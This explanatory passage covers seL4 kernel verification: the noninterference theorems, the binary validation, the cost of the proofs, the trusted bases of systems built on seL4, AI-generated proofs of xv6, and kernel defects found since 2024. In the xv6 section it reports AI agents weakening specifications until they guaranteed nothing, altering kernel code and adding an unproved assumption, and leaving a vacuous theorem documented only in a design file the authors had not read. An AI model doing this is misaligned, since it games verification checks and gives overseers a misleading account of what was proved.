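Reading is harder to capture than writing because it does not change the data that was read. If component A's memory changes, comparing the states before and after does not show whether the change depended on one of B's secrets. That requires a comparison with a second, hypothetical execution in which B's secret is different. If A ends up in the same state both times, it has received no information about the secret.

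For this theorem, the team divided the system into partitions. P's view consists of everything that P can read, plus anything that the kernel reads and then reveals to P. The notation s ≈ₚ t means that states s and t look the same to P. An arrow, Q ⇝ P, means that the policy allows information to flow from Q to P. Now take any two reachable states s and t in which the same partition Q is running, and let s′ and t′ be the states one step later. The condition is:

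If s ≈ₚ t, and if also s ≈<sub>Q</sub> t whenever Q ⇝ P, then s′ ≈ₚ t′.

P's next view must be the same whatever data Q holds, unless Q may send information to P. In that case, the condition compares only states in which Q's view is also the same, so P's next view may depend on what is in Q's view. Outside these views, s and t can differ in any way.

Unwinding, a general method described in *Formalization of Security* (Barthe, 2026), derives noninterference over whole executions from facts about single steps. The resulting theorem for seL4 covers any number of steps. If two executions start with the same data in partition P and in every partition whose information could reach P through permitted flows within those steps, the executions are indistinguishable to P at the end.

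Klein and colleagues describe the theorem as a variant of intransitive noninterference. The military rules are transitive, so if information may flow from unclassified to secret and from secret to top secret, it may also flow directly from unclassified to top secret. Rushby's encryption device needs an intransitive policy because, on the line that bypasses the encryption, the red component may send to the censor and the censor may send to black, but red may not send to black directly. The theorem then guarantees that red's data can reach black only through the censor, but a separate proof is needed to show that the censor stops what it should.

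### Two programs and one permitted channel

Suppose A may send messages to B, but B may not send anything to A. B's mailbox has room for one message. A holds the value 1 and sends it to B.

Sending from A to B, which the policy permits, passes the test. The test of what B may learn compares only starting states in which A's data are the same, so the same message arrives in both. If the policy did not allow A to send to B, the test would also include a starting state in which A holds 0. The mailbox would then contain different values, and the kernel would fail.

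The opposite direction is less obvious. Two starting states can look the same to A but differ in whether B has emptied its mailbox. When the mailbox is full, one possible kernel silently discards a message, while another reports back to A.

| B's mailbox before A sends | What A sees if the kernel is silent | What A sees if the kernel reports |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | its own value, 1 | 1 and "delivered" |
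| Full | its own value, 1 | 1 and "mailbox full" |

The silent kernel satisfies the condition because A sees the same thing in both cases. The reporting kernel violates it. B can send a secret to A one bit at a time by emptying the mailbox or leaving it full, even though the policy allows no flow from B to A.

A kernel that tells A whether its message arrived does not violate integrity, because while A runs, the kernel changes only A's memory and B's mailbox, and A has permission to change both. Confidentiality therefore needs its own theorem, and for that theorem to hold, A must not be able to find out whether its message arrived. For similar reasons, seL4's policies distinguish synchronous sending, in which the sender waits for the receiver, from asynchronous sending. The theorem also requires that no partition can destroy an object it shares with another, because the disappearance would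 be a signal.

### Why the scheduler had to change

Ordinary refinement does not preserve confidentiality. Klein and colleagues give an example in which a specification sets a variable that A can read to either 0 or 1, without stating which. A program that sets the variable to 0 when B's secret is 1, and to 1 when the secret is 0, refines this specification because both values are allowed, but it reveals the secret to A.

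The abstract scheduler had the same problem. It could pick any ready thread, so a correct implementation could let the choice depend on a secret. The team wrote a second version of the abstract specification without any choices whose outcome a partition could see. They proved confidentiality for this version and then extended the result to the C code.

The kernel's code had to change as well. In the original scheduler, one partition's activity could affect when another ran. The new scheduler gives the partitions fixed turns and uses priorities only within a partition. Until 2026, developers had to build a single schedule into the kernel for the whole life of the system. In June of that year, Proofcraft (2026), a company founded by the leaders of the seL4 verification, delivered a verified version that can load different schedules while the system runs. A system can now use long turns while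 its virtual machines start up and shorter ones afterwards.

The confidentiality theorem has stricter conditions than the integrity theorem. It requires all device interrupts except the timer's to be off, so drivers have to keep checking whether their devices need attention. The theorem also covers only the information channels in its model of the machine, and that model does not include time.

### Checking what the compiler produced

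The 2009 proof stopped at the C code and assumed that the compiler translated it correctly. The team used GCC, which according to Heiser has hundreds of thousands of lines of code. GCC could contain a bug, or it could follow different semantics for C than the proof assumed.

The team first tried CompCert, a compiler that has its own correctness proof. The verified kernel crashed because the instructions for linking, the stage that joins the compiled pieces into one program, relied on GCC-specific behavior. This was easy to fix. A more serious problem was that kernel programmers deliberately break some rules of the C standard, for example by treating a number as a memory address. As Klein and colleagues understand it, CompCert's theorem applies only to programs that obey those rules.

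Sewell, Myreen and Klein (2013), in *Translation Validation for a Verified OS Kernel*, therefore kept GCC and checked its output. The check has four steps:

1. The binary goes into HOL4, another proof assistant, as a plain string of numbers. A model of the Arm processor from Cambridge, which researchers have tested extensively against real chips, gives each instruction its meaning.
2. A tool derives a mathematical function from the instructions for each C function and proves that the two agree.
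3. Other tools convert this function, and the meaning that the earlier proofs gave to the C code, into the same simple graph language.
4. Two automatic solvers, Z3 and SONOLAR, try to prove that the binary version refines the C version. For loops, the tool looks for points where the two executions match and then uses induction.

The check succeeded for every function in the original proof when GCC used its first level of optimisation. At the second level, which developers normally use, it had succeeded for 214 of 266 functions by 2014. The check cannot handle functions that operate the hardware through special instructions, and the earlier proofs had already assumed that those functions were correct.

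With this check, nobody has to trust GCC. If GCC drops the address check from a system call, the binary no longer matches the C code and the proof fails. It also no longer matters whether the team understood the C standard correctly, because the higher-level proofs are about one mathematical reading of the C code and the binary has to match that same reading. An error in the checking tools could still do harm, but only if it hid a real mismatch.

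### What trust in the proof checker remains

Isabelle lets users write "sorry" in place of a missing part of a proof and provisionally accepts the theorem. The team removed the last "sorry" on 29 July 2009, according to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News*. Since then, trusting the proof has meant trusting Isabelle rather than the people who wrote the proof.

Isabelle's design limits how much of its code people have to trust, because only its checking core can create a theorem. The tools that search for proofs can be arbitrarily complicated, since the core checks every step they find. A bug in such a tool may prevent a proof from succeeding, but it cannot make Isabelle accept a false theorem. Isabelle can also export a complete proof for a separate, small program to check. The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* names one more assumption, that the axioms of higher-order logic do not contradict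 each other, and a contradiction there would also undermine much of mathematics.

The evidence for the binary is somewhat weaker because Z3 and SONOLAR do not offer the same level of assurance as Isabelle. Sewell (2014), in *Formal Replay of Translation Validation for Highly Optimised C*, worked on repeating their reasoning inside Isabelle, but his example proof was still incomplete. The proofs from the security policy down to the C code are all in Isabelle, while the final step from C to the binary depends on several tools. The Foundation agrees with Heiser that the proof checker is a minor worry, and considers the assumptions about hardware and unverified code much more likely to cause problems.

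### Starting in the right state

The security theorems assume an initial state that conforms to the policy, and some program has to create that state. When seL4 starts, it gives the first user program capabilities to all the free memory. If this program hands out one capability too many, the theorems may apply only to a policy that nobody wanted, or may not apply at all.

Developers can describe the intended system in a language called capDL, listing every object and capability. An initialiser program then creates the objects and distributes the capabilities. The team proved that the initialiser's design either stops the machine or produces a state with exactly the objects and capabilities in the description, apart from their physical addresses. In 2014, a proof of the initialiser's C code was still future work.

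### Where the proofs stand in 2026

No single version of seL4 has all its features and all its proofs. Each set of proofs holds for a verified configuration, which is an exact combination of processor, options and features. The table combines the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* with later announcements. "No" means the Foundation lists no completed proof.

| Processor and configuration | Functional correctness of the C code | Binary | Integrity | Confidentiality | System initialisation |
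|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 32-bit Arm, as a hypervisor | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| 64-bit Arm, as a hypervisor | Yes | No | Yes (2025) | Yes (August 2026) | In progress |
| 64-bit RISC-V | Yes, except the fast path | Yes (2021) | Yes (2021) | Yes (2021) | No |
| 64-bit RISC-V, mixed-criticality | Yes (June 2026) | No | No | No | No |
| 64-bit Intel-type | Yes, except the fast path | No | No | No | No |

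Small differences between configurations can affect which proofs apply. The 32-bit Arm configuration that has every proof does not support floating-point arithmetic, which processors use to calculate with fractions. A similar configuration for another board does support it, but has only the proof of functional correctness.

On 21 August 2026, Proofcraft announced the confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm, completed with funding from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. Together with the earlier integrity proof, it shows that the kernel's C code isolates the programs running on it on these processors, under the usual assumptions. This version has no binary proof, so its users still have to trust the compiler. The RISC-V version has had one since 2021, the first for any 64-bit processor.

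The mixed-criticality configuration (MCS) is for machines on which vital tasks share a processor with less important ones, as in a car. For example, it can limit a network driver to 2 microseconds in every 10, so that the driver runs promptly without delaying the brakes. MCS changed large parts of the kernel's code and interface. Proofcraft finished proving MCS functionally correct on RISC-V in June 2026 and is now adapting the proof to 64-bit Arm. The security theorems do not yet cover MCS on any processor.

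All of these proofs apply to a kernel on a single processor core, although most modern processors have several. The refinement proofs treat each kernel operation as one uninterrupted step, but a second core could change the same data partway through. Proofcraft is therefore working on a multikernel, which runs a separate copy of seL4 on each core. The seL4 Foundation's *Development Roadmap* schedules that project to finish in the third quarter of 2028. Until then, no configuration that runs seL4 on several cores at once has a complete proof.

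## How small must the base be, and what does it cost to verify?

The seL4 proofs cover a kernel of roughly ten thousand lines of code. Whether the same methods could cover a larger trusted base depends mainly on how much effort they take, and the effort spent on seL4 is unusually well documented.

### The bill for seL4

seL4's developers needed 2.2 person-years to write the 2009 kernel (8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly code) and its Haskell prototype, and about 20 more to prove the kernel functionally correct. Klein and colleagues list the effort for this proof and the later ones, partly from weekly records and partly from rough, conservative estimates:

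| Work | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Prototype and C code | 2.2 |
| General proof tools and libraries | 9 |
| Abstract and executable specifications | 0.5 |
| Proof connecting the two specifications | 8 |
| Proof connecting the C code to the executable specification | 3 |
| Fast path | 0.4 |
| Integrity and confidentiality | 4.1 |
| Binary | 2 |
| capDL model of the kernel, with its proof | 2 |

The rows add up to about 31 person-years. The nine spent on tools and libraries would not have to be repeated, so Klein and colleagues estimate that a similar new kernel would take eight person-years, six of them for the proof. A standard model for estimating software effort predicts four person-years for the same code without a proof. The security proofs took little effort because they could build on the proof of functional correctness. The integrity proof took about seven person-months, roughly a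 tenth of what the team thinks a direct proof about the C code would have taken.

The two refinement proofs came to about 165,000 lines of Isabelle, or 19 lines of proof for every line of C. By 2014, the team was maintaining 480,000 lines of proofs and specifications.

The seL4 kernel and its functional correctness proof cost $362 per line of code, and repeating the work would cost an estimated $127 per line. The security proofs added $78 per line. The industry's rule of thumb for Common Criteria certification at EAL6 is $1,000 per line. (The 2009 paper gave $10,000, which Klein and colleagues correct as a typing error.) So seL4 and its correctness proof cost about a third as much per line as a certification that demands less of the code. However, the certification figure also covers an outside evaluation and the documents it requires, which the seL4 figure does not.

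Invariants took up 80 percent of the work on the first refinement proof. They also largely determine how much effort later changes take. Heiser and his co-authors describe a new system call, combining several existing ones, that took a day to write and less than a week to verify. They also report that adding reply capabilities, which let a program answer a message exactly once, changed less than 5 percent of the code but broke many assumptions about how capabilities are created and destroyed. Repairing the proof took about a person-year, or 17 percent of the original effort.

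### Why proof grows faster than the specification

Matichuk, Murray and colleagues (2015), in *Empirical Study Towards a Leading Indicator for Cost of Formal Software Verification*, looked for a way to predict how long a proof will be. Matichuk and colleagues analysed 15,018 lemmas (intermediate theorems) with about 215,000 lines of proof. The lemmas came from seL4 and from the two largest software verifications in the Archive of Formal Proofs, a public collection of Isabelle proofs. The study found a consistent quadratic relationship between the size S of a formal statement and the size P of its proof. For some constant c,

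P ≈ c · S².

If the statement doubles in size, the proof becomes about four times as long. A system with a specification ten times as large as seL4's would need about a hundred times as much proof. If effort grew in proportion to proof length, the 11 person-years spent on the proofs specific to seL4 would become 1,100 person-years.

If the larger system consists of ten independent modules, each with a specification the size of seL4's, ten proofs at 11 person-years each would take 110 person-years, plus the work of proving that the modules fit together. Dividing a specification into n equal parts reduces the total for the individual proofs from c · S² to n · c · (S/n)², which is c · S²/n.

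This extrapolation is less certain than the finding behind it, because the study measured lines of proof for individual statements, not person-years for whole systems. The division also helps only if each module's specification can leave out how the others work internally. A microkernel does not divide well because, as Klein and colleagues note, reducing a kernel to its essentials leaves parts that depend heavily on one another.

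The prospects for verification are better outside the kernel, because the kernel can enforce the boundaries between modules. Heiser, Velickovic and colleagues (2025) draw this conclusion in *Fast, Secure, Adaptable*, which describes LionsOS, an operating system for embedded devices that runs on seL4. They split LionsOS into small, single-purpose components in the hope that each can eventually be verified separately. The 2015 result therefore limits the size of any single piece much more strictly than it limits the total.

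### Kernels designed for automatic proof

Another way to reduce the work of verification is to change the kernel so that a machine can do the proof alone. Hyperkernel is the best-known example. It is verified by symbolic evaluation, in which a tool executes the code with symbols in place of actual values. At each branch, the tool follows both sides and records the condition for each. This produces a formula that describes every possible run, and an automatic solver checks whether any run violates the specification.

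This works only if the formula stays finite and fairly small. A loop that can run any number of times would make it grow without limit. Hyperkernel therefore has a finite interface, in which every system call ends after a bounded number of steps. For example, when a system call needs a free entry in a table, a conventional kernel searches the table. With a finite interface, the program can name the entry it wants, and the kernel only checks that it is free. The search moves to user mode, where a mistake harms only the program that made it.

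Hyperkernel also keeps interrupts off during system calls, so the tool doesn't have to consider what might happen in the middle of one. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level to verify the xv6 OS kernel*, point out that verifiers that rely on these restrictions do not support concurrency (overlapping activities inside the kernel) or many other features of an ordinary kernel. Heiser and colleagues add that automatic techniques severely limit how complex the code can be.

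The table compares four approaches. Its last two columns draw on Kaashoek and Zeldovich and, for Atmosphere, on *safeL4* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2027).

| Kernel | Property proved | Method | Limits and remaining trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| CertiKOS | Functional correctness on several cores | Refinement through many layers, with a verified compiler | Proof does not model direct memory access or the hardware's reading of page tables |
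| Hyperkernel | Functional correctness | Symbolic evaluation and an automatic solver | Finite interface, no interrupts during system calls |
| Komodo, a security monitor for Arm processors | Functional correctness and isolation of protected programs | Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier, applied to assembly code | Machine model leaves out much hardware detail |
| Atmosphere | Functional correctness, memory safety and absence of leaks | Verus, a verifier for the Rust language | Trusts Verus, its solver, the Rust compiler and some low-level code |

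CertiKOS shows that proofs can cover multiple processor cores and fine-grained locking, which the seL4 proofs do not, but it also took several person-years of expert work. Atmosphere's proof depends on more software than seL4's does, because Isabelle's small core checks every step of the seL4 proof down to the C code.

Tock, an operating system for small chips, is also written in Rust. Schuermann, Campbell and colleagues (2025) report in *Tock* that the system runs on tens of millions of computers, mostly in security chips that check whether a laptop or server is starting the right software. Tock isolates ordinary programs with the processor's memory protection, but most of its drivers only through Rust's rules, which the compiler checks. Xu and colleagues count about 4,800 lines of code linked into the kernel. They also include the Rust compiler in the trusted base, because a compiler that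 accepted a forbidden operation would let one driver interfere with the others.

A separate project, TickTock, has verified the isolation of programs in Tock. Amazon has applied formal verification to its Nitro Isolation Engine, which keeps cloud customers' virtual machines apart. Both are closer to ordinary commercial use than most research kernels.

### A payment terminal, part by part

A small kernel can be part of a large trusted base. The difference in size can be seen in a real product, a point-of-sale terminal that Heiser and colleagues built on LionsOS and seL4 using a small Arm board. They count its code by component, and the totals below group their figures.

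| Part | Lines of code | In the trusted base? |
|---|---|---|
| seL4 | about 10,000 | Yes |
| Drivers for the network, serial port, I²C bus and timer | 1,296 | Yes |
| Components that share these devices among programs | 816 | Yes |
| Microkit support library and message queues | 1,031 | Yes |
| Network and file libraries, virtual-machine monitor and other support code | 65,933 | No |
| Linux guest with the graphics driver | not counted | Depends on the hardware |
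| Firmware and boot loader | not counted | Yes |
| Tool that generates the initial configuration | not counted | Yes |

The trusted parts that have a line count total about 13,100 lines, and nearly a quarter of those lines are outside the kernel. That is very small for a machine with a network connection and a display. The total is this low mainly because each program in LionsOS has its own copy of the network code as a library, so the other programs do not have to trust its 16,280 lines.

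The drivers are small because each does very little. The network driver has 397 lines of code, compared with 10,678 for the Linux driver for the same hardware. The smaller driver translates between the device and a standard interface, while separate components decide which program gets which packet. It cannot read the packets because the memory that holds them is outside its address space.

A network driver still belongs to the trusted base because of direct memory access. The driver tells the network device where in memory to put incoming data, and a faulty driver could supply an address inside the kernel. An IOMMU blocks such writes by checking devices' memory accesses, much as page tables check those of programs. But the board must have an IOMMU, and the system must configure it correctly. The LionsOS group listed "a clean model for IOMMU support" among its current work for the seL4 Summit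 (2026), the annual meeting of the kernel's developers and users.

Writing a graphics driver from scratch would have been a huge job, so the terminal runs the existing Linux driver inside a virtual machine, with a 33-megabyte Linux kernel image. If the hardware confines the graphics device to the guest's memory, nobody needs to trust any of this Linux code with the rest of the machine. If it does not, a bug anywhere in the guest's kernel could expose the whole terminal, and the trusted base grows from thousands of lines to a whole Linux kernel.

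The line count also leaves out the firmware and boot loader, which run before seL4 and could load a modified kernel. On servers, the firmware also tells the system which memory exists. In a proposal for the Summit, Daniel Schwyn of Neutrality suggests moving the code that interprets such information out of seL4 into a separate component that runs earlier. This would separate the verified code more cleanly from the rest, but users would still have to trust the new component. A group at Fraunhofer AISEC reduced the trusted base of a protected virtual machine by replacing its standard firmware and boot loader with a minimal one.

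The last missing part is the tool that generates the terminal's initial configuration, since an error there could connect two programs that should be separate. The payment application is also trusted with whatever card data it can read.

The kernel's entry in the table also needs a qualification. LionsOS programs use scheduling contexts, a feature of the mixed-criticality version of seL4, and the proof of that version is still unfinished for 64-bit Arm, the terminal's processor type. The terminal's base is small, but the proofs do not yet fully cover the kernel, its largest counted component.

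Work on the remaining parts has begun. According to another abstract for the Summit, the company Galois verified an existing network driver written in C, together with a model of its device that the engineers had to reconstruct from the datasheet. Liam Murphy of UNSW Sydney warns that datasheets are often wrong or incomplete. His group instead extracts specifications from the hardware's design files, which is possible only if the manufacturer makes them available.

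### What AI had done to the price by late 2026

At the start of 2026, AI still had trouble with seL4's proofs. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) describes a theorem that human experts had proved in three steps but that language models failed to prove, even after several rounds of error messages from the proof assistant.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification*, did better by training a model on seL4's proofs. The model is small enough to run on a company's own computers. It proved 51.67 percent of 660 seL4 theorems absent from its training data. The best earlier result was 27.06 percent, but on a different set of 340 theorems. The model received each theorem's finished statement and the relevant definitions and lemmas, all written by people, so the test covered only the last stage of verification.

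By September, Kaashoek and Zeldovich had used AI agents to verify the whole kernel of xv6, a Unix-like teaching system from MIT that was not designed for verification. It has 6,657 lines of C and assembly code. Unlike seL4, it has a file system and drivers inside the kernel, and it runs on several cores at once.

The proof covers the exact bytes that the processor executes and uses the official formal model of RISC-V processors. It therefore includes the boot and assembly code and removes the compiler from the trusted base. It also covers sudden power failures and direct memory access by the disk. One theorem describes what the screen may show when a user types certain commands. The proof also implies that no program in xv6's sandbox can change any files except those its parent had already opened for it.

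The project took 102 days, including developing the proof framework. Subscriptions to Claude, the AI system that wrote the proofs, cost less than $3,000, and the authors also rented several computers. Even if both authors worked on it full time, the project took less than 0.6 person-years, compared with about 20 for seL4's functional correctness proof.

The subscription price probably understates the computing cost. *Just Type It in Isabelle!* (2026) lists one of Anthropic's models at $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens (a token is a short piece of text). At those rates, the xv6 project's output and new input would have cost about $18,000, excluding any charge for the far larger amount of input stored for reuse. That is still a small fraction of the roughly $3 million that seL4's cost per line implies.

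The xv6 proof does not establish noninterference, so one program might still be able to learn another's secrets. Unlike the seL4 proof, it also does not show that system calls finish. But it covers concurrency and hardware details that the seL4 team excluded because they would have made the proof much harder. The agents wrote about 1.27 million lines of proof and related definitions, or 190 for each line of the kernel. People could hardly have maintained that much text, but the proof assistant checks all of it.

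AI has also reduced the effort of updating proofs when code changes. Every new version of xv6 moves instructions to different addresses and breaks proofs throughout the project. Across 26 such updates, the median took 35 minutes of agent time and two human prompts, and the longest took about 12 hours. No xv6 update changed the design as deeply as reply capabilities changed seL4, but the difference between hours and a person-year is still large.

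*AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (Hickey, 2026) reports a project with an even wider scope. In five weeks, one researcher directed AI agents in work on application code, a verified compiler, a small operating layer and a RISC-V processor, whose design went to a chip factory. No person reviewed the proofs. Hickey reserved human attention for the statements to prove, the designs and the choices between alternatives.

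### Does a cheaper proof make the specification cheaper?

Writing seL4's abstract specification took four person-months, about 2 percent of the effort for functional correctness. At the project's rates, that work cost more than $40,000, many times the price of the xv6 subscriptions. Once agents write the proofs, specifying what to prove becomes one of the largest costs.

Kaashoek and Zeldovich found that agents were good at completing proofs but poor at choosing the concepts in which to state them. The agents first specified the file system in terms of individual disk blocks, and the specifications became so long and fragile that the agents could not finish. Kaashoek and Zeldovich then made them define files, directories and the directory tree as separate concepts, and the agents completed the proofs. In several other attempts, an agent produced more and more lemmas for days without getting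 closer to its goal. Each time, Kaashoek and Zeldovich discarded the work and wrote a more precise description of the task. They typed about 160,000 words of instructions in total, roughly three times the length of their paper.

Early in the project, some agents also rewrote a function's specification to make its proof easier, occasionally until it guaranteed nothing. One agent couldn't verify a function because of a bug in xv6, so it changed the kernel's code and added an unproved assumption. The researchers responded by keeping specifications and proofs in separate files and checking which assumptions the final theorem used.

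Neither measure could catch a theorem that was true but useless. The proof assistant accepted a theorem about surviving a power failure because its proof was correct, but the theorem was empty because it assumed that every restart began with a fresh copy of the original disk. An agent had recorded this in a long design document that the authors had not read in full. They learned of it near the end of the project, when they asked an agent whether all the work was complete.

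To know what the final xv6 theorem means, a reader has to understand about 4,600 lines of definitions, not counting the official processor model, which is more than 21,000 lines long. These 4,600 lines are more than two-thirds the length of the kernel. Many of them describe devices and memory, and another project could reuse them. But about 1,600 lines describe what the system should show its user, and nobody can take those from a standard library.

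AI makes it easier to find some mistakes in a specification. One method was to give an agent a rough draft and ask for a proof that was expected to fail, because the places where it failed showed what had been overlooked. Having several agents review a design before anyone tried to prove it correct also exposed many problems within hours.

This method works when a specification is too weak for the next proof or contradicts the code. It does not help when the code matches a specification that describes unwanted behavior. In xv6, a request to terminate process number 0, which does not exist, marked an unused entry in the process table, and some later program died as soon as it started. This broke none of the kernel's internal rules. The bug came to light only when a written description of what the system call did looked surprising.

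## What do the proofs assume, and where have those assumptions failed?

One of the xv6 theorems was empty because of an assumption that nobody had checked. The seL4 proofs also depend on assumptions, but the developers have published them in plain language. The seL4 Foundation considers this list a strength because anyone who wants to trust the kernel can examine a few small pieces instead of thousands of lines of code. Defects the developers fixed between 2024 and 2026 show how well this works in practice.

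### What each assumption excuses

About 340 lines of the seL4 kernel for Arm processors are written in assembly because C cannot express what they do. Versions for other processors need a similar amount. This code saves a program's registers when a system call enters the kernel, restores them on the way out, and operates some hardware directly. The proofs assume that all of this code is correct, so every theorem about seL4 would still be true even if the code failed to restore a register and one program received a value that belonged to another.

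Another 1,200 or so lines of code boot the kernel. The proofs assume that the kernel is already in memory and in a consistent initial state, so they do not cover this code. The developers proved an earlier version of the boot code correct against an executable specification, but the current proofs do not include it. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) lists new checks on the information that the boot code receives, including the list of memory regions. Boot and assembly code together come to more than 1,500 lines, which is a lot compared with the roughly 10,000 lines of the verified kernel.

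The proofs also assume that the kernel correctly manages the processor's caches, which hold copies of recently used memory, and its translation lookaside buffer (TLB), which holds copies of recently used page-table entries. Suppose the kernel takes frame 7 away from the hostile program in the earlier example and gives it to another program. The kernel deletes the entry from the page table, but it must also remove any copy from the TLB, or the processor will go on letting the hostile program read frame 7. The proofs further assume that cache and TLB operations have no effect on the kernel's own behaviour, which the Foundation describes as "true if they are used correctly".

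Address translation causes a further difficulty because the kernel's own memory accesses go through it. The team worked out the conditions under which memory behaves normally for the kernel and proved that the kernel meets them, but Isabelle could not check whether those conditions were complete. The Foundation acknowledges that this part of the proof leaves room for human error.

The proofs assume that the hardware works as the formal model describes, which requires that nobody has tampered with it and that it is running within its operating conditions. If a cosmic ray changes a value in memory, the proofs no longer guarantee what the kernel will do.

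The assumption about direct memory access is probably the hardest to meet in practice. The proofs assume that only the processor accesses memory, which is false on a machine with an ordinary network card or disk. According to the seL4 Foundation, the proofs carry over to a machine with such devices only if someone formally verifies the drivers. An IOMMU can confine the devices instead, but the Foundation notes that none of the verified configurations accounts for one. A system builder who uses an IOMMU therefore trusts the hardware and the unverified code that controls it, instead of trusting each driver. This is usually worthwhile, because one mechanism then contains many drivers.

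Some systems built with the Microkit, a widely used set of tools for making seL4 systems with a fixed structure, lacked that protection. Versions before 2.3.0 left the IOMMU off on 64-bit Intel-type machines, so a faulty driver could have directed a device to overwrite the kernel. The seL4 Foundation's *Microkit Release 2.3.0*, which accompanied seL4 16.0.0 in July 2026, turned the IOMMU on by default for these machines.

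Even a device that never accesses memory can be dangerous. On some processors, a program can halt the whole system by writing to a read-only device register. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 13.0.0 Release* (2024) also closed off a device on RISC-V machines that the kernel depends on for timer interrupts and that programs should never have been able to use.

The remaining assumption is that the hardware model includes every channel through which information can leak. This is false, because the model omits timing channels, but only the confidentiality theorem relies on it.

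### Critical defects in configurations without proofs

The seL4 release notes for versions 13.0.0 to 16.0.0 describe seven security-relevant defects. The developers rated five critical, and four of those were in configurations that have no proofs. The table draws on the notes for 13.0.0 and 16.0.0 and on the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 14.0.0 Release* (2025). Version 15.0.0, from March 2026, had no security-relevant fixes.

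| Fixed in | Configuration | Fault | Consequence | Oldest affected version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13.0.0 (July 2024) | Arm hypervisor on several cores | Null pointer in interrupt handling for virtual machines | System crash | 12.0.0 |
| 13.0.0 (July 2024) | 64-bit Arm, not as a hypervisor | Cache operation on memory without write permission | System crash | 5.0.0 |
| 14.0.0 (November 2025) | Intel-type hypervisor | Incorrect records of virtual processors | System crash | 4.0.0 |
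| 16.0.0 (July 2026) | 64-bit Intel-type hypervisor with 64-bit guests | Jump to an address that an attacker could choose | Attacker's code runs in kernel mode | 13.0.0 |

Functional correctness rules out null-pointer errors, so a proof for that configuration could not have succeeded while this one was present. The hypervisor fault fixed in 16.0.0 was the most serious, because the others could only stop the machine. To exploit it, an attacker needed control of both a guest and its virtual-machine monitor, the ordinary program that manages the guest.

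All four faults required capabilities that most programs on a well-designed system do not have. In systems built with the Microkit or with CAmkES, an older framework for the same purpose, ordinary components rarely hold them. But virtual-machine monitors hold some of them, as do the components that allocate memory in systems that create programs at run time.

People were using these configurations for real work. Mathieu Mirmont of Neutrality, a company building a cloud hosting platform on seL4, found and fixed the incorrect records of virtual processors, a fault present since version 4.0.0. According to the notes for version 13.0.0, the combination of several cores and hypervisor mode was neither verified nor thoroughly tested, but was "generally assumed to be working".

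### How easily a kernel loses its verified status

In *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean?*, Andronick warns that downloading seL4 does not give someone a verified kernel. The source code contains many options. Before compilation, a preprocessor leaves out the code for options the builder has not selected and writes the rest to a single file. Isabelle and the compiler both work from this file.

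Anna, in *Which code is verified?*, a discussion on the seL4 forum, describes a test for whether a change affects what the proofs cover. A developer changes an option or a line of code, regenerates the file and compares it with the old one. If the two are identical, the change does not affect what the proofs cover. If they differ, the existing proofs do not cover the new code until someone repairs them.

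Changing one setting is therefore enough to void the guarantee. Turning on debugging or profiling voids it, as does adding a second processor core. An option that lets programs call the firmware on Arm machines also voided it until the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 15.0.0 Release* (2026) made that option available in verified builds.

Before seL4 16.0.0, builders who accepted the defaults could get a kernel that the proofs did not cover, because two Arm options had default values that differed from those in the verified builds. The developers then changed both defaults to match. Every Arm platform that seL4 supports has also had a verified configuration since 14.0.0, and with each release the seL4 Foundation publishes a record of which version of the proofs belongs to it.

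Even a kernel built from exactly the right file is not fully proved. According to Anna, every C function in the file has a proof, is covered by an explicit assumption, or never runs once the kernel has started. Another developer in the discussion adds that the verification tools read a lot of start-up code that nobody has proved anything about.

### A crash in the most thoroughly proved configuration

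Two of the defects fixed in 16.0.0 also affected verified configurations. These two are the most informative because the kernel failed even with the proofs in place.

One defect in seL4 could crash the system on 32-bit Arm processors when the kernel was not running as a hypervisor. Programs sometimes ask the kernel to do cache maintenance on a page of memory, for example so that a device will see the latest data. The kernel did not check whether the page still had a valid page-table entry. If it had none, the operation caused a fault inside the kernel and stopped the whole machine. The developers rated the defect critical and found that it was in every earlier version. It affected even the 32-bit Arm configuration that all of seL4's proofs cover.

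The proofs could not reveal the missing check because they assumed that cache operations do not affect the kernel's behaviour. That is true only if the kernel uses them correctly, and here it did not. The assumption thus covered both the assembly instructions that operate the cache and the circumstances in which the rest of the kernel calls them. Someone who carefully reviewed the 340 lines of assembly code might have found no errors there and missed the defect.

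An attacker needed more authority than most components have, as with the faults in unverified configurations. Microkit and CAmkES systems do not give their components the necessary capabilities. In other systems, any component with capabilities to unallocated memory could create what it needed.

The other defect involved a register called PAR_EL1, which holds the result of an address translation. When seL4 ran as a hypervisor on Arm, it did not save and restore this register properly as it switched between virtual machines, so one guest's operating system could overwrite a value that another was about to read. The defect did not affect ordinary programs, and the developers rated its severity as medium.

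Proofcraft completed the machine-checked integrity proof for 64-bit Arm in April 2025. For more than a year afterwards, that configuration had this defect, which the release notes describe as a "limited compromise of integrity". The defect does not contradict the theorem, because the theorem assumes that the kernel switches registers correctly.

A third case, fixed in 13.0.0, also involved caches. On some Arm platforms, the kernel cleared memory before reusing it, but the zeros did not reach main memory, so a program that bypassed the cache could still see the old contents. The developers thought an attack unlikely because real systems do not normally reuse memory across security boundaries, but they accepted that the fault "breaks functional correctness" in one sense, since memory that should have been clear was not. The release notes do not name the affected platforms, so it is unclear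 whether any had a verified configuration.

### Faults that came to light during new proofs

People found some faults while extending the proofs to more of the kernel. Ryan Barry found one while working on the integrity proof for seL4 as a hypervisor on 64-bit Arm, and Alison Felizzi discovered it independently. When a virtual-machine monitor changed a guest's timer settings, the kernel sometimes restored the old ones. Version 14.0.0 fixed this.

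Proofcraft finished the functional correctness proof for this processor in April 2024, before the release of 13.0.0, which still contained the fault. Proving that the code matched its specification was apparently not enough to rule out the fault. Either the specification allowed the old settings to return, or the fault was in an operation that the proof assumed to be correct.

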